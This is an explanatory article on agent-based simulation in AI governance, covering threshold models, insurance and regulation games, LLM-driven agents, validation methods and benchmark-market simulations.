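# Agent-based simulation in AI governance and incident response: uses and validation

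## What is an agent-based simulation, and where is it used in AI governance?

An agent-based simulation is a computer model in which individual actors, called agents, follow decision rules and affect one another. Their interactions produce an overall outcome that the modeller did not program directly. Agents can represent people, firms, governments or software. Epidemiologists use these simulations to study how disease spreads between people, and economists use them to study markets and supply chains. In AI governance, the field concerned with the laws, standards and institutions that steer artificial intelligence, the agents are usually AI developers, regulators, business customers, incident responders and AI systems.

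Modellers use agent-based simulation to study governance regimes, incident response and deployment. For governance regimes, they simulate how developers and firms adapt to a rule such as an audit requirement, a licence or an insurance scheme. For incident response, they simulate how responders detect and contain an AI incident, in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside what its operator allowed. For deployment, they simulate AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks on their own) working among users and other AI agents, and look for problems that no single agent would show in isolation.

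A government can rarely compare its economy under an AI law with the same economy without that law, but a modeller can make this comparison in a simulated economy. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) proposes that regulators test their ideas this way before adopting them, to expose unintended consequences rather than to predict outcomes.

### The parts of a simulation

Macal (2018), in *Tutorial on Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation*, lists three elements of an agent-based model: agents with their attributes and behaviours, relationships that determine who interacts with whom, and an environment. "Behaviour" here means the process that links what an agent senses to what it decides and does. No central authority directs the agents, and each usually interacts with only a few others at a time.

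Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) used an agent-based model in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* to study whether firms would adopt AI tools more readily if they could insure against the damage those tools sometimes do. The agents are 300 firms in 11 industries, four AI vendors, four private insurers and a backstop insurer. The firms differ in size, sensitivity to risk and how much their peers influence them.

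Each firm sees only three of the four vendors at a time. The program picks one with equal chances and the other two by a weighted draw that favours vendors with heavy marketing, a good reputation and a fit with the firm's industry. The firm also receives news of its peers' adoption, past incidents and the level of panic in the market. It then decides whether to do without AI, use AI uninsured, or use AI with insurance. Firms then bargain with vendors and insurers over terms.

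The insurance model runs for 100 rounds, covering 300 simulated days. In each round, the program updates the market, vendors and insurers publish offers, firms see their share of the offers, firms propose actions, the parties negotiate, and the program settles gains, losses and claims. Incidents in the current round stay hidden until settlement, so firms can't act on them in advance. To supply the losses, the researchers had a real AI agent attempt office tasks, such as file cleanup and email drafting, 68,058 times in an isolated workspace and converted its failures into simulated damage.

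A run is one execution of the whole sequence. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random draws, so that another researcher can repeat them. Using the same seed for two runs also makes comparing them fairer. Yuan and colleagues ran each of three seeds twice, once with insurance and once without, so both versions of the market had the same random start.

The last part is the measured outcome. AI adoption ended at 84.38% with insurance and 74.97% without, and the average number of bankrupt firms was 1.33 with insurance and 4.33 without. Those averages come from three runs of 300 firms each, so the totals are only 4 and 13 bankruptcies, and a few more seeds could change counts that small. The fall in bankruptcies follows fairly directly from the accounting, since a firm that receives a payout has more cash. The rise in adoption depends on how the simulated managers weigh the prospect of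 a payout, which is much harder to model correctly.

A compact notation covers nearly all models of this kind. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SocioVerse2*, write behaviour as

B = f(P, E)

where P is the population, E the environment and f the procedure that turns the two into behaviour B. A second function g then carries the consequences forward, so that the environment in round t + 1 is

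E(t+1) = g(E(t), B(t)).

A policy enters as a change to E while P and f stay as they were.

### Five developers and a safety test

In a model small enough to work by hand, five AI developers all test their systems for safety before release. Testing takes time, and each developer will stop once the number of rivals that have stopped reaches its threshold. A developer with threshold 0 stops whatever the others do, and one with threshold 4 keeps testing until all four rivals have stopped. In each round, every developer counts the rivals that had stopped by the end of the previous round and stops testing if the count has reached its threshold. No developer resumes testing.

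If the five developers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, only the developer with threshold 0 stops testing in round 1. In round 2, the developer with threshold 1 sees that one rival has stopped and stops too. Two have now stopped, so the developer with threshold 2 stops in round 3, and by round 5 all five have stopped. If the second developer's threshold is 2 instead of 1, only the first developer stops, because each of the others needs at least two rivals to have stopped.

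| End of round | Developers without testing (thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3, 4) | Developers without testing (thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The average threshold is 2.0 in one industry and 2.2 in the other. A survey of the developers' attitudes would show almost no difference between the industries, yet one loses all its safety testing and the other keeps four-fifths of it.

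The model comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who adapted the idea of a threshold from Thomas Schelling's work on residential segregation. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes 100 people in a square, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. If these thresholds run from 0 to 99, all 100 people riot. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, only one person riots. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the crowds are almost identical. He warned that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a group does.

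The general rule is r(t+1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the proportion of people who have joined by time t and F(x) is the proportion whose threshold is x or lower. The process stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter showed that sudden jumps also occur when thresholds follow a bell curve rather than an artificially even spread. With 100 people and a mean threshold of 25, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six as the standard deviation increases, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2.

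Suppose the program draws each of the five thresholds at random from 0 to 4, with equal chances, instead of assigning them by hand. Of the 3,125 possible draws, all five developers drop testing in 41%, none does in 33%, exactly one does in 13%, and two or three do in the remaining 13%. The average is about 2.5 developers, which is close to the rarest outcomes. Two runs with the same assumptions but different random seeds could therefore end with all five developers dropping testing in one and none in the other. Granovetter made the same calculation for crowds of 100 drawn from a city with evenly spread thresholds, and found that about half of them would produce either no rioters or only one.

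The outcome also depends on which agents can see each other. If the developer with threshold 0 drops its tests in secret, the other four, with thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and 4, see no defectors and keep testing. Granovetter reports simulations in which friends count for more than strangers. In most versions, the most common result was a single rioter, in a crowd where everyone would otherwise have rioted. Bravo's public version of the model, *Granovetter's threshold model of collective behaviour*, is written in NetLogo, a programming environment for agent-based models, and lets readers place the agents on different networks and see the result.

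### Rules, language models and human players

The five developers are rule-based agents, which means a person specified exactly what each will do in every situation it can encounter. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) describes such agents as usually built from hand-crafted rules, utility functions (formulas that score each option's value to the agent) and simplified equations. They need little computing power and are easy to inspect, but they adapt poorly, and modellers often have to redesign them by hand for a new setting.

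LLM-driven agents use a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to make decisions. Instead of setting a threshold, the modeller would describe the developer, its finances and its public commitments, add that two rivals have stopped testing, and ask the model what the developer does next. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes the approach as giving agents roles, personalities, motives and memories in ordinary language. The best-known early example is Smallville, a virtual town where Park and colleagues placed 25 such agents, which began to cooperate in ways that nobody had programmed. Platforms with thousands to millions of agents followed in 2024 and 2025.

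Agents that use language can do things that a threshold model has no way to represent, such as drafting laws. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) simulates five LLM-driven agents sharing a fishery that will collapse if they take too much. They can write rules for themselves, fine a member for an excessive catch, move resources between members or expel someone, and they record a memory of each round before the next begins. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group and then voted them down. It is harder to explain why they did this than why the fifth developer dropped its tests. *Too Human to Model* (2025) argues that the realism of LLM-driven agents can make a model less valid and harder for the modeller to interpret.

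Hybrids combine the two. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) recommends one such design, in which the LLM proposes an action and a rule-based program checks whether the simulated world permits it. If the LLM proposes that a bankrupt developer buy a new data centre, for example, the program blocks the purchase because the developer has no money. The insurance model is a hybrid of this kind. An LLM, Qwen3-8B, makes the firms' choices and conducts their negotiations, while ordinary code keeps the accounts, enforces contracts and pays claims. The code stops a firm from switching vendors in the middle of a contract, even if the LLM proposes it.

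In a tabletop exercise, unlike in any of the three kinds of simulation, people make the decisions themselves as they talk or play through their response to a scenario. A modeller can restart five simulated developers 3,125 times and change one threshold while keeping everything else fixed. Human players remember what happened, so an organiser cannot rerun an exercise with them from the same starting point, and each session is close to a single run. However, human players bring knowledge and habits that a modeller would otherwise have to guess, and they gain experience from taking part.

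### Verification, calibration, validation and robustness checks

Four kinds of test apply to these models, and writers often confuse them. Verification means checking that the program does what its designers intended. For the five developers, we can compare the program's output with the hand calculation. A correct program must report that all five stop when the thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, and that only one stops when they are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4. If the programmer types "greater than" where the rule requires "at least", the developer with threshold 0 never stops, and the program returns zero. Sargent (2013), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, recommends using traces, which here would mean following one developer through the rounds and checking each decision.

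Verification involves no evidence about the world, and its results can look more impressive than they are. Under the heading of experimental validation, Yuan and colleagues report a test of "bounded attention". It rejects the hypothesis that firms see all four vendors, because every firm saw exactly three in every decision. But the code limits the list to three. As they acknowledge, the test confirms that this limit works. It doesn't show how many vendors real managers consider.

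Calibration means setting a model's parameters so that its output matches known data. Suppose five real developers had dropped a safety test one after another. A modeller could reproduce this history perfectly by assigning them thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the order they dropped the test. Granovetter calls this procedure tautological because the thresholds come from the events they are supposed to explain. The history would fit equally well if every developer had a threshold of 0 and all five were reacting to the same pressure from investors, some more slowly than others. The difference matters for policy, because a regulator who keeps the first developer testing would preserve all five testing programmes if the thresholds run from 0 to 4, but only one if they are all 0.

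Validation means testing whether a model is good enough to stand in for the real system for a stated purpose. According to Sargent, a model that has to answer several questions needs a separate judgement of validity for each, and its builders should decide how much accuracy they require before they build it or very early in the work. The five-developer model is good enough to prove that similar industries can end very differently, because one worked case is enough to prove that. Using the model to forecast whether actual companies will abandon testing would require evidence that they respond to their rivals' numbers at all, and then a comparison with events not used to calibrate it.

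Granovetter describes one such comparison by David Dozier, who had records from 23 Korean villages of the month in which each woman first adopted family planning, if she did. Dozier fitted equations for the women's thresholds on 18 villages and used them to predict adoption in the other five. When the equations explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the threshold model did worse than standard statistical methods. When they explained more than about half, it did far better, and its predictions were often nearly perfect. Granovetter still advised caution, because some of the variables were impossible to measure before the adoptions took place.

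A robustness check tests whether a result survives reasonable changes in design, wording, parameters or language model. In Granovetter's model, people never make mistakes. To test what happens if they sometimes do, Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced the strict threshold with a probability of joining that rises smoothly as the crowd approaches the threshold. People then err about 3% of the time on average. Among groups of 100 with bell-curve thresholds near Granovetter's tipping point, a quarter mobilised almost completely under the strict rule and the rest failed. Occasional errors made the outcome more predictable, with nearly every group mobilising fully within 25 rounds.

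Groups of 10 stayed almost as unpredictable as before, and five developers make an even smaller group. But a single mistake can also change their result. In the industry with thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4, four developers keep testing. If any one of those four drops its tests by mistake and fails to restore them, the number that have stopped rises to two. That meets every remaining threshold of 2, and within a few rounds all five developers have stopped testing.

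## What can a simulation be for, other than prediction?

Agent-based simulations have at least five uses: forecasting an outcome, forecasting what will happen if a government adopts a given policy (a conditional forecast), explaining a mechanism, exploring possible futures and training people. The table illustrates each use with the example of the five AI developers who stop testing for safety once enough of their rivals have stopped.

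| Purpose | What the modeller claims | What would show the claim wrong | Example question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting an outcome | This will happen, within this range, by this date | The date passes and the outcome lies outside the range | How many of the five will still be testing in a year? |
| Conditional forecast | If the government adopts this policy, that will follow | The government adopts the policy and something else follows | How many will be testing in a year if the law requires audits? |
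| Explaining a mechanism | These rules of behaviour are enough to produce this pattern | The pattern disappears when incidental details of the model change | How could an industry drop its tests when most of its members would rather keep them? |
| Exploring possible futures | This plan works under some assumptions and fails under others | A plausible assumption that the modeller left out reverses the result | Under what conditions would an audit law fail to keep developers testing? |
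| Training people | People who practise on the simulation will handle a new case better | They do no better on a new case than people who never practised | Can a regulator's staff notice the first developer to stop, and act in time? |

A forecast is the easiest of these claims to check, provided the modeller commits to it before anyone knows the outcome. Fitting data the modeller had already seen doesn't count, because calibration alone can produce a fit.

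A conditional forecast is harder to test. If the government never passes the audit law, nobody learns whether the forecast was right. If it does, the law's effect remains uncertain unless researchers can compare the country with a similar one that has no such law.

An explanation can be a claim about what could happen or about what did happen. The five-developer model shows that testing could collapse because developers copy one another. To claim that testing in a real industry collapsed for this reason, a modeller would also need evidence from that industry, such as internal emails in which managers cite their rivals' decisions.

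Using a simulation for training does not imply that the rehearsed events will occur, but the training can do harm if the simulation rewards a response that would fail in reality.

Sargent's rule about judging validity separately for each use also applies when people use an existing model for a new purpose. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, used a simple computer model to illustrate how delayed feedback between population, industry and resources could end in collapse. The book warned that its graphs were not exact predictions for any particular year, but many readers took them as forecasts and critics attacked them as such. In the Cévennes National Park in France, farmers played role-playing games about pine trees spreading into their pastures, then asked to use the model behind the games to plan their land management. The original model was only meant to support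 discussion, so the modellers had to build a new version with finer spatial detail.

In the insurance model of Yuan and colleagues, AI adoption was higher with insurance. This suggests that insurance could raise adoption by the route the model describes. It would be the same mistake to read the result as a conditional forecast for a real scheme, because it comes from three seeds and a population of simulated managers.

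### Explanation without a forecast

Epstein (2008), in *Why Model?*, complained that people assume any model they are shown is meant to predict, and he listed sixteen other reasons to build one. Some concern understanding, such as explaining something, showing its core dynamics, suggesting analogies, and revealing that something apparently simple is complex or the reverse. Others would help a policymaker, such as setting plausible bounds on outcomes, identifying core uncertainties, demonstrating trade-offs, offering options during a crisis and disciplining debate. Models can also be used to train practitioners, educate the public and promote a scientific habit of mind. Researchers can use them to guide data collection, raise new questions, test how robust a prevailing theory is and expose accepted wisdom that conflicts with the data.

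At least one item on the list involves prediction. A modeller who says that outcomes will stay within a certain range is making a loose forecast. Epstein thought forecasting might well be feasible, especially for statistical regularities such as the distribution of epidemic sizes.

Epstein's main defence of modelling is that everyone already does it. Anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is using a model whose assumptions are hidden and haven't been checked for consistency. When such people ask Epstein whether he can validate his model, he asks whether they can validate theirs. Writing the model down lets other people repeat the work and see which assumptions matter. That is a good reason to prefer an explicit model to an unstated one, but it doesn't make the explicit model right, and people can trust a guess too much because it comes from a computer program.

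Epstein's best-known example of explanation without prediction is plate tectonics, which explains earthquakes but doesn't let us predict when and where the next one will strike. In social science, the standard example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, from *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). Schelling arranged 35 stars and 35 zeros in random order along a line. Each represents a person who wants at least half of their eight nearest neighbours, four on either side, to be of their own kind. Anyone dissatisfied moves to a place that meets this condition.

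These preferences allow almost perfect integration. If stars and zeros alternated along the line, everyone except a few people near the ends would have exactly four neighbours of their own kind and would stay. But a random order contains clusters, and 26 of the 70 people in Schelling's line start out dissatisfied. When a star leaves, the stars nearby lose a neighbour of their own kind, so some who were content may now want to leave too. When it moves in elsewhere, it can make the zeros there dissatisfied in the same way. The moves produce far more separation than anyone's preferences require.

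Schelling's model shows that sharp segregation can arise without a strong desire for it. It doesn't establish what caused segregation in any actual city. Schelling left out organised exclusion, legal and illegal, and sorting by income, but he didn't claim that either mattered less than individual choice. An online notebook entry, *The Schelling Model* (2012), calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has nothing to do with how racial segregation in America arose.

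Thompson and Derr (2009), in *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict*, objected that Epstein had separated explanation from prediction too sharply. Plate tectonics does predict roughly where earthquakes occur, and they argued that it explains earthquakes only as far as it can predict them. They also predicted from Schelling's model that integrated neighbourhoods should be full of intolerant people trying to leave, and that segregated ones should contain tolerant people who are embarrassed to live there. They suspected that research would confirm this, but offered no data. Their prediction also relies on changing the model so that dissatisfied families move to the next available home at random, which means people who want segregation keep landing in mixed areas. In Schelling's model, people choose where they go, so those who want segregation would probably find it.

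Troitzsch (2009), in *Not All Explanations Predict Satisfactorily, and Not All Good Predictions Explain*, traced much of the disagreement to the word "prediction". It can mean saying how a type of system can behave, how a particular system will soon behave, or what state that system will reach. For the developers, these would be the claims that an industry can suddenly stop safety testing, that this industry is about to, and that four of its five developers will have stopped by December. A good explanation always supports the first kind of claim but may not support the third. Troitzsch noted that even a correct model of a stock market couldn't forecast the date of a crash, because nobody could supply it with every trader's beliefs and intentions. A regulator would have the same difficulty measuring the developers' thresholds.

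Successful prediction doesn't guarantee a good explanation. As Troitzsch noted, Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses well with a model we now know to be wrong.

### One best model or many plausible ones

Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, asked what a model is good for when nobody can test its predictions. His *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) distinguishes two uses of models. Consolidative modelling combines what people know about a system into one model and uses it to predict the system's behaviour. Exploratory modelling runs computational experiments under many plausible assumptions, without treating any run as the likely future. It suits problems of deep uncertainty, in which people don't know, or can't agree on, the right model or the probabilities.

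Bankes (1992) had set out the reasoning a year earlier in a study for the US Army, *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*. The study describes a fictional combat simulation that is meant to include everything that could affect a battle. It grows to several million lines of code and needs hundreds of thousands of inputs, so its operators can run only a few cases. Critics find unrealistic results, and the programmers respond by adding more detail. The project eventually grows too large to sustain and collapses, and work on a successor begins at once.

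In Bankes's view, the underlying problem was that the models couldn't be tested, not that they were large. Engineers have built very large, successful simulations of airflow and nuclear explosions because they can check the results against experiments. Nobody can run repeated experiments to check a model of combat in a third world war. Adding detail to a model that nobody can test makes it look more realistic without making it more reliable. In *Tools and techniques for developing policies for complex and uncertain systems*, Bankes (2002) argued that agent-based models make this problem worse, because they represent systems that no simpler model can predict in detail. Finding the policy that performs best in a single best-estimate model is therefore a poor way to choose one.

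In exploratory modelling, each run shows how the model behaves, and the analyst uses many runs to build an argument. Bankes compared the computer to a blackboard, which helps people work through the details of an argument but gives them no reason to accept its conclusion. The analyst might look for results that hold in every plausible model, the worst cases, or the conditions under which spending money makes a difference.

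Suppose a regulator can force one of the five developers to keep testing, and plans to choose the one most ready to stop. Nobody knows the developers' thresholds, so the modeller tries all 3,125 combinations of thresholds from 0 to 4. All five developers keep testing in 74% of the combinations, compared with 33% if the regulator does nothing. The 74% would be the plan's chance of success only if every combination were equally likely, and there's no reason to think they are. More usefully, the modeller finds that the plan fails exactly when at least two developers have a threshold of 0. The regulator now knows to investigate whether a second developer would stop testing even if no rival had.

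The calculation favors the plan, since it assumes that the regulator picks the right developer and enforces the order perfectly. If the plan fails even then, it will also fail with weaker enforcement. Bankes recommended this kind of argument, which allows a firm conclusion without a precise forecast.

However, all 3,125 combinations share the assumption that developers respond to the number of rivals that have stopped. If real developers respond mainly to their customers, every combination leaves out the main influence on their decisions. For this reason, Bankes wanted analysts to compare different models as well as different settings of one model. He accepted that nobody can examine every plausible model, so analysts have to use their judgement about which to include.

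### Asking a simulation for answers

In *Human-Simulation Interaction*, a paper for a workshop on policy simulation, Chen (2026) says that LLM-driven agents may make exploration less likely. Older agent-based tools usually have sliders for the parameters and a way to run many cases at once, so users naturally ask how the result changes with the assumptions. LLM-driven agents work by question and answer, and Chen argues that people come to use the whole simulation the same way. A policymaker describes a housing rule, reads what the simulated tenants do, judges whether it sounds plausible and moves on to another scenario, perhaps without ever finding out which conditions affected the result.

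Chen thinks that better accuracy alone won't end policymakers' distrust of these simulations. If they treat a simulation as a forecast, they will judge it by whether its predictions are right, and for many policy problems nobody can know that in advance. They will also see differences between runs as errors, although those differences could show how much the outcome depends on a particular assumption. Language models may add to the problem because they tend to produce probable outputs, which makes unusual scenarios rarer.

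The argument is plausible, but Chen did not test it on users. The nearest evidence in the paper is a study by Stadler and colleagues, which found that students who asked a language model questions reasoned less deeply, even when the answers were accurate. Those students were researching a scientific question, so the result may not apply to policymakers comparing laws. An LLM-driven simulation can also be used for systematic comparison rather than conversation, as in the paired runs of the insurance model. Chen agrees that such use is possible and expects the problem mainly among policymakers who see only the interface. An experiment could give two groups of officials the same simulation, one through a chat window and the other through a grid of runs, and compare how many in each group find the conditions under which a plan fails.

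Chen proposes that users judge an exploratory tool by whether it raised considerations they hadn't anticipated and whether changing the conditions meaningfully changed the results. A bad simulation could appear to pass both tests, since unrealistic agents can be surprising and can respond strongly to small changes. Chen concedes that exploration can produce false confidence as easily as insight. Accuracy still matters, because if the agents react to an audit law in ways that real developers never would, a thousand runs will not reveal where the law fails.

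### Choosing a policy still involves prediction

Futurists like to say that every policy is a prediction, as Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) reports. A government that requires safety audits expects them to do more good than harm, and if it had no expectations about their effects, it would have no reason to prefer them to anything else. Exploratory modelling also involves prediction, because a modeller who decides which assumptions are plausible enough to include is making a rough judgement of probability.

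In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) propose combining the two approaches, so that planners imagine several plausible futures and estimate how likely each one is. The probabilities would help them decide which dangers to prepare for first. *Can policymakers trust forecasters*, from the US think tank IFP, argues that forecasting can improve government decisions even if it is only somewhat more accurate than expert judgement.

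How much prediction a decision needs depends on the options. Forcing two of the five developers to keep testing never protects fewer testing programmes than forcing one, whatever their thresholds. If a second order took no money or effort, the regulator could choose it without estimating any probabilities. Robust decision making is a method for finding plans that do acceptably well across many futures, so that the choice depends as little as possible on such estimates. But a second order does take money and effort, and it adds nothing if only one developer would have stopped unprompted. To decide whether it is worthwhile, the regulator needs at least a rough idea of how likely a second developer is to stop unprompted.

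## What have simulations of AI regulation found?

Researchers have simulated AI regulation in several ways, including as a game between developers and regulators, a market based on test scores, and an insurance scheme. Most of these models explain a mechanism or explore possibilities, and their numbers are not forecasts.

Some results of these simulations follow from how the agents affect one another, as when five developers with slightly different thresholds all stop testing. Others come directly from an assumption. In the insurance model of Yuan and colleagues, for example, every firm saw exactly three vendors because the code allowed no more. A simulation adds no evidence for results of this second kind, although they may still be true.

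### Users, developers and regulators

In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) built a game that several later studies have adapted. It uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour spreads when people copy others who are doing better. Each encounter involves one member from each of three populations: users, AI developers and regulators. The user decides whether to adopt an AI system. The developer either builds the system safely, at extra cost, or cuts corners. The regulator decides whether to pay to monitor developers and punish unsafe ones.

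The table shows what each of them earns if the user adopts the system. The values come from *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), which uses a later version of the game. The user earns 4 from adopting a safe system, and the developer and regulator each earn 4 from any adoption. Safe development lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5, and enforcement lowers the regulator's by the same amount. A fine lowers an unsafe developer's payoff by 1.5, and imposing it lowers the regulator's by another 0.5.

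| Developer | Regulator | User earns | Developer earns | Regulator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | −0.4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Does not enforce | −0.4 | 4 | 4 |

If the user stays away, nobody earns anything, but a safe developer and an enforcing regulator still lose the 0.5 they each spent.

Strategies spread by imitation. At each step, one agent compares its average payoff with that of a random member of its own population, and copies that member's strategy with probability

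p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × d))

where d is the other agent's payoff minus its own, and b sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. With b = 1 and a difference of 2, exp(−2) is about 0.135, so p = 1/1.135 = 0.88. An agent copies an equally successful neighbour half the time, and one that is doing worse by 2 about 12% of the time. A smaller b makes copying more random. With b = 0.1, a difference of 2 gives a probability of only 0.55. Agents also switch strategy at random now and then, so a strategy that has died out can return. From these rules, Alalawi and colleagues calculated how much of the time each population would spend on each strategy.

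In the basic game, safe development dies out apart from these random switches. The regulator receives its payoff of 4 whenever the user adopts, so it always does better by not enforcing. As regulators copy one another, enforcement disappears. Developers then earn 4 from unsafe systems and 3.5 from safe ones, so they stop building safe ones. Finally, users stop adopting, because an unsafe system leaves them worse off than no system. If unsafe AI were still slightly useful to them, they would keep using it. A heavier fine changes none of this, because no regulator remains to impose it.

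The collapse starts from the assumption that regulators care about their income and that this income does not depend on enforcement. Alalawi and colleagues had in mind cases where a government hands enforcement to others, such as private audit firms. The assumption fits those firms better than it fits a public agency with a fixed budget and a legal duty to enforce. The later steps come from the interaction between agents. No rule in the program makes fines useless, but they become useless once regulators stop enforcing.

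Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the government rewards a regulator for catching an unsafe developer. With the values in the table and a reward of 2, the regulator gets 5 for enforcing against an unsafe developer, 3.5 for enforcing against a safe one, and 4 for doing nothing. If every user adopts, enforcing is therefore better for the regulator only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Below that share, regulators enforce less and unsafe development returns. The reward produced some safe development and some trust, provided that unsafe AI was not too risky. With a third of developers unsafe, users would still gain on average as long as an unsafe system harmed them less than twice as much as a safe one benefited them.

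The second remedy is conditional trust, where users adopt AI only if the regulator has a good record. A regulator that does not enforce attracts no users and earns 0 instead of 4, while one that enforces among safe developers earns 3.5. As a result, more regulators enforce, and developers then prefer the 3.5 they earn from a safe system to the 2.5 from an unsafe one after a fine. This works unless enforcement is too expensive. If it cost 5 instead of 0.5, a regulator overseeing safe developers would lose 1 in each encounter and would do better to stop enforcing.

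Conditional trust also needs enough willing users at the start. Even if every developer is safe, the benefit of enforcement exceeds its cost of 0.5 only when more than an eighth of users will adopt under a good regulator. More importantly, users in the model have accurate knowledge of each regulator's record at no cost, whereas real users would have to get it from somewhere. *Trust or Check?* (2026) defines trust differently, as checking a developer's behaviour less often. Its conclusion also depends on how much checking costs, because developers can shift more and more risk onto users when the cost is high.

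### Language models playing the same game

Buscemi and colleagues replaced each of the three populations with one LLM-driven agent and described the payoffs to the agents in text. All three agents used either GPT-4o, from OpenAI, or Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. Newer models have since replaced both. The agents could not communicate and played either one round or ten. Enforcement reduced the regulator's payoff by 0.5 in some games and 5 in others, and the regulator received a reward of varying size for catching an unsafe developer.

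In the single-round games, conditional trust had opposite effects on GPT-4o and Mistral Large agents. GPT-4o agents playing users mostly refused to adopt AI when they could not take the regulator's record into account. With conditional trust, which let them do so, adoption, safe development and enforcement all became more common. Mistral Large agents often cooperated without conditional trust, even when enforcement was expensive. With it, they mostly ended up with no adoption, unsafe development and no enforcement. A government using these simulations to decide whether to publish regulators' records would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which model it used.

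The payoffs allow both outcomes. When enforcement costs little and trust is conditional, a user, developer and regulator who all cooperate would each lose by changing alone. But if the user stays away, the developer is unsafe and the regulator does nothing, none of them can gain by changing alone either. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that each model's training data determined which of these two stable outcomes its agents reached. GPT-4o's cooperation when enforcement cost 5 is harder to explain, because at that cost a regulator that enforces against a safe developer loses money.

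In the single-round games, each agent chose without seeing what the others did, so the results measure how a language model responds to a description of a game, not how agents interact. In the ten-round games, the agents could react to earlier choices. With GPT-4o, developers and regulators cooperated at first but did so less as the game went on, while users' trust stayed low. With Mistral Large, trust and cooperation fell at first and then recovered.

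The researchers also gave one agent at a time a personality, such as a risk-taking user or a strict regulator, in single-round games with conditional trust and low enforcement costs. This made the two models' results more similar. Most of these games ended without adoption, safety or enforcement, although the imitation model predicts cooperation under those conditions.

### Adding the media

Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, asked how users would learn whom to trust. They added commentators as a fourth population, meaning journalists and other opinion leaders who advise users on whether to adopt an AI system. A commentator can pay to investigate, which always produces correct advice, or guess and sometimes be wrong. Commentators gain or lose reputation depending on whether their advice is correct.

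When commentators always investigated developers and reported accurately, safe development survived without any enforcement. A developer caught with an unsafe system found no customers and earned 0, while a safe developer earned 3.5, so losing customers was a worse punishment than the fine. When accurate commentators investigated regulators instead, the game worked much as it did with conditional trust. Safe development survived unless both enforcement was very expensive and users got some benefit even from unsafe AI.

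The modellers had assumed that an investigation always uncovers the truth, so it is hardly surprising that accurate reporting can replace enforcement. The less obvious result is about the commentators' own incentives. If all users follow the advice, investigating pays only when

q × (g + l) > c

where q is the probability that a guess is wrong, g is the reputation gained from correct advice, l is the reputation lost from wrong advice and c is the cost of investigating. If guesses are wrong half the time and an investigation costs 0.5, then g + l has to be greater than 1. If an investigation costs 5, it has to be greater than 10. With too little reputation at stake, accurate reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased.

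Balabanova and colleagues recommend making developers and regulators more transparent, which would lower c. In their model, relying on the media is also risky because regulators stop enforcing when commentators keep developers honest. If the commentators then stop investigating, users have no other protection.

The researchers also gave this version to GPT-4o and Mistral Large in single-round games. Commentators investigated when correct advice brought enough reputation, and regulators never enforced while commentators were watching developers. Both results match the imitation model, but the wording of the prompt makes them hard to interpret. The published prompt first describes a lenient regulator, a fast developer and a user who rejects AI, and then their opposites. It then lists payoffs for "Option A" and "Option B" without explaining that Option A means the strict regulator, the cautious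 developer and the user who adopts AI. A language model could choose sensibly from the payoffs alone, but one that matched the options to the descriptions in order would reverse the options for all three roles.

### Public and private benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. If the tasks are public, developers can train their systems to do well on them without making the systems more useful. Evaluators can make this harder by keeping the tasks private. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford University and the University of British Columbia, simulated an AI market to test whether private benchmarks predict user satisfaction better than public ones.

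The simulation has six developers, one evaluator, one regulator, one media actor, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of consumers. A run lasts 40 rounds, each representing a month. In the LLM-driven runs, a language model makes decisions for the developers, the regulator and the funders, while the consumers and the media follow fixed rules. In the rule-based runs, all actors follow fixed rules. The main comparison used 50 rule-based seeds and 10 LLM-driven seeds for each condition.

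Each round, developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. The evaluator publishes scores, accidents may happen and the media report on them. Consumers, the regulator and funders then respond in turn, and their decisions affect developers' budgets and options in the next round. In one LLM-driven run, the market leader lost 36 percentage points of market share in a single round after a critical incident. The regulator ordered an audit five rounds later, and the company's share had recovered to about 68% by round 40.

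Every AI system in the simulation has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. A benchmark score is a weighted sum of these abilities, plus random error. User satisfaction is also a weighted sum, but its weights reflect what users need. Developers can't see a benchmark's weights, so they estimate them from their scores and invest in the abilities that seem to raise them. The researchers then compared each benchmark's score with the satisfaction of the users whose needs it matches best.

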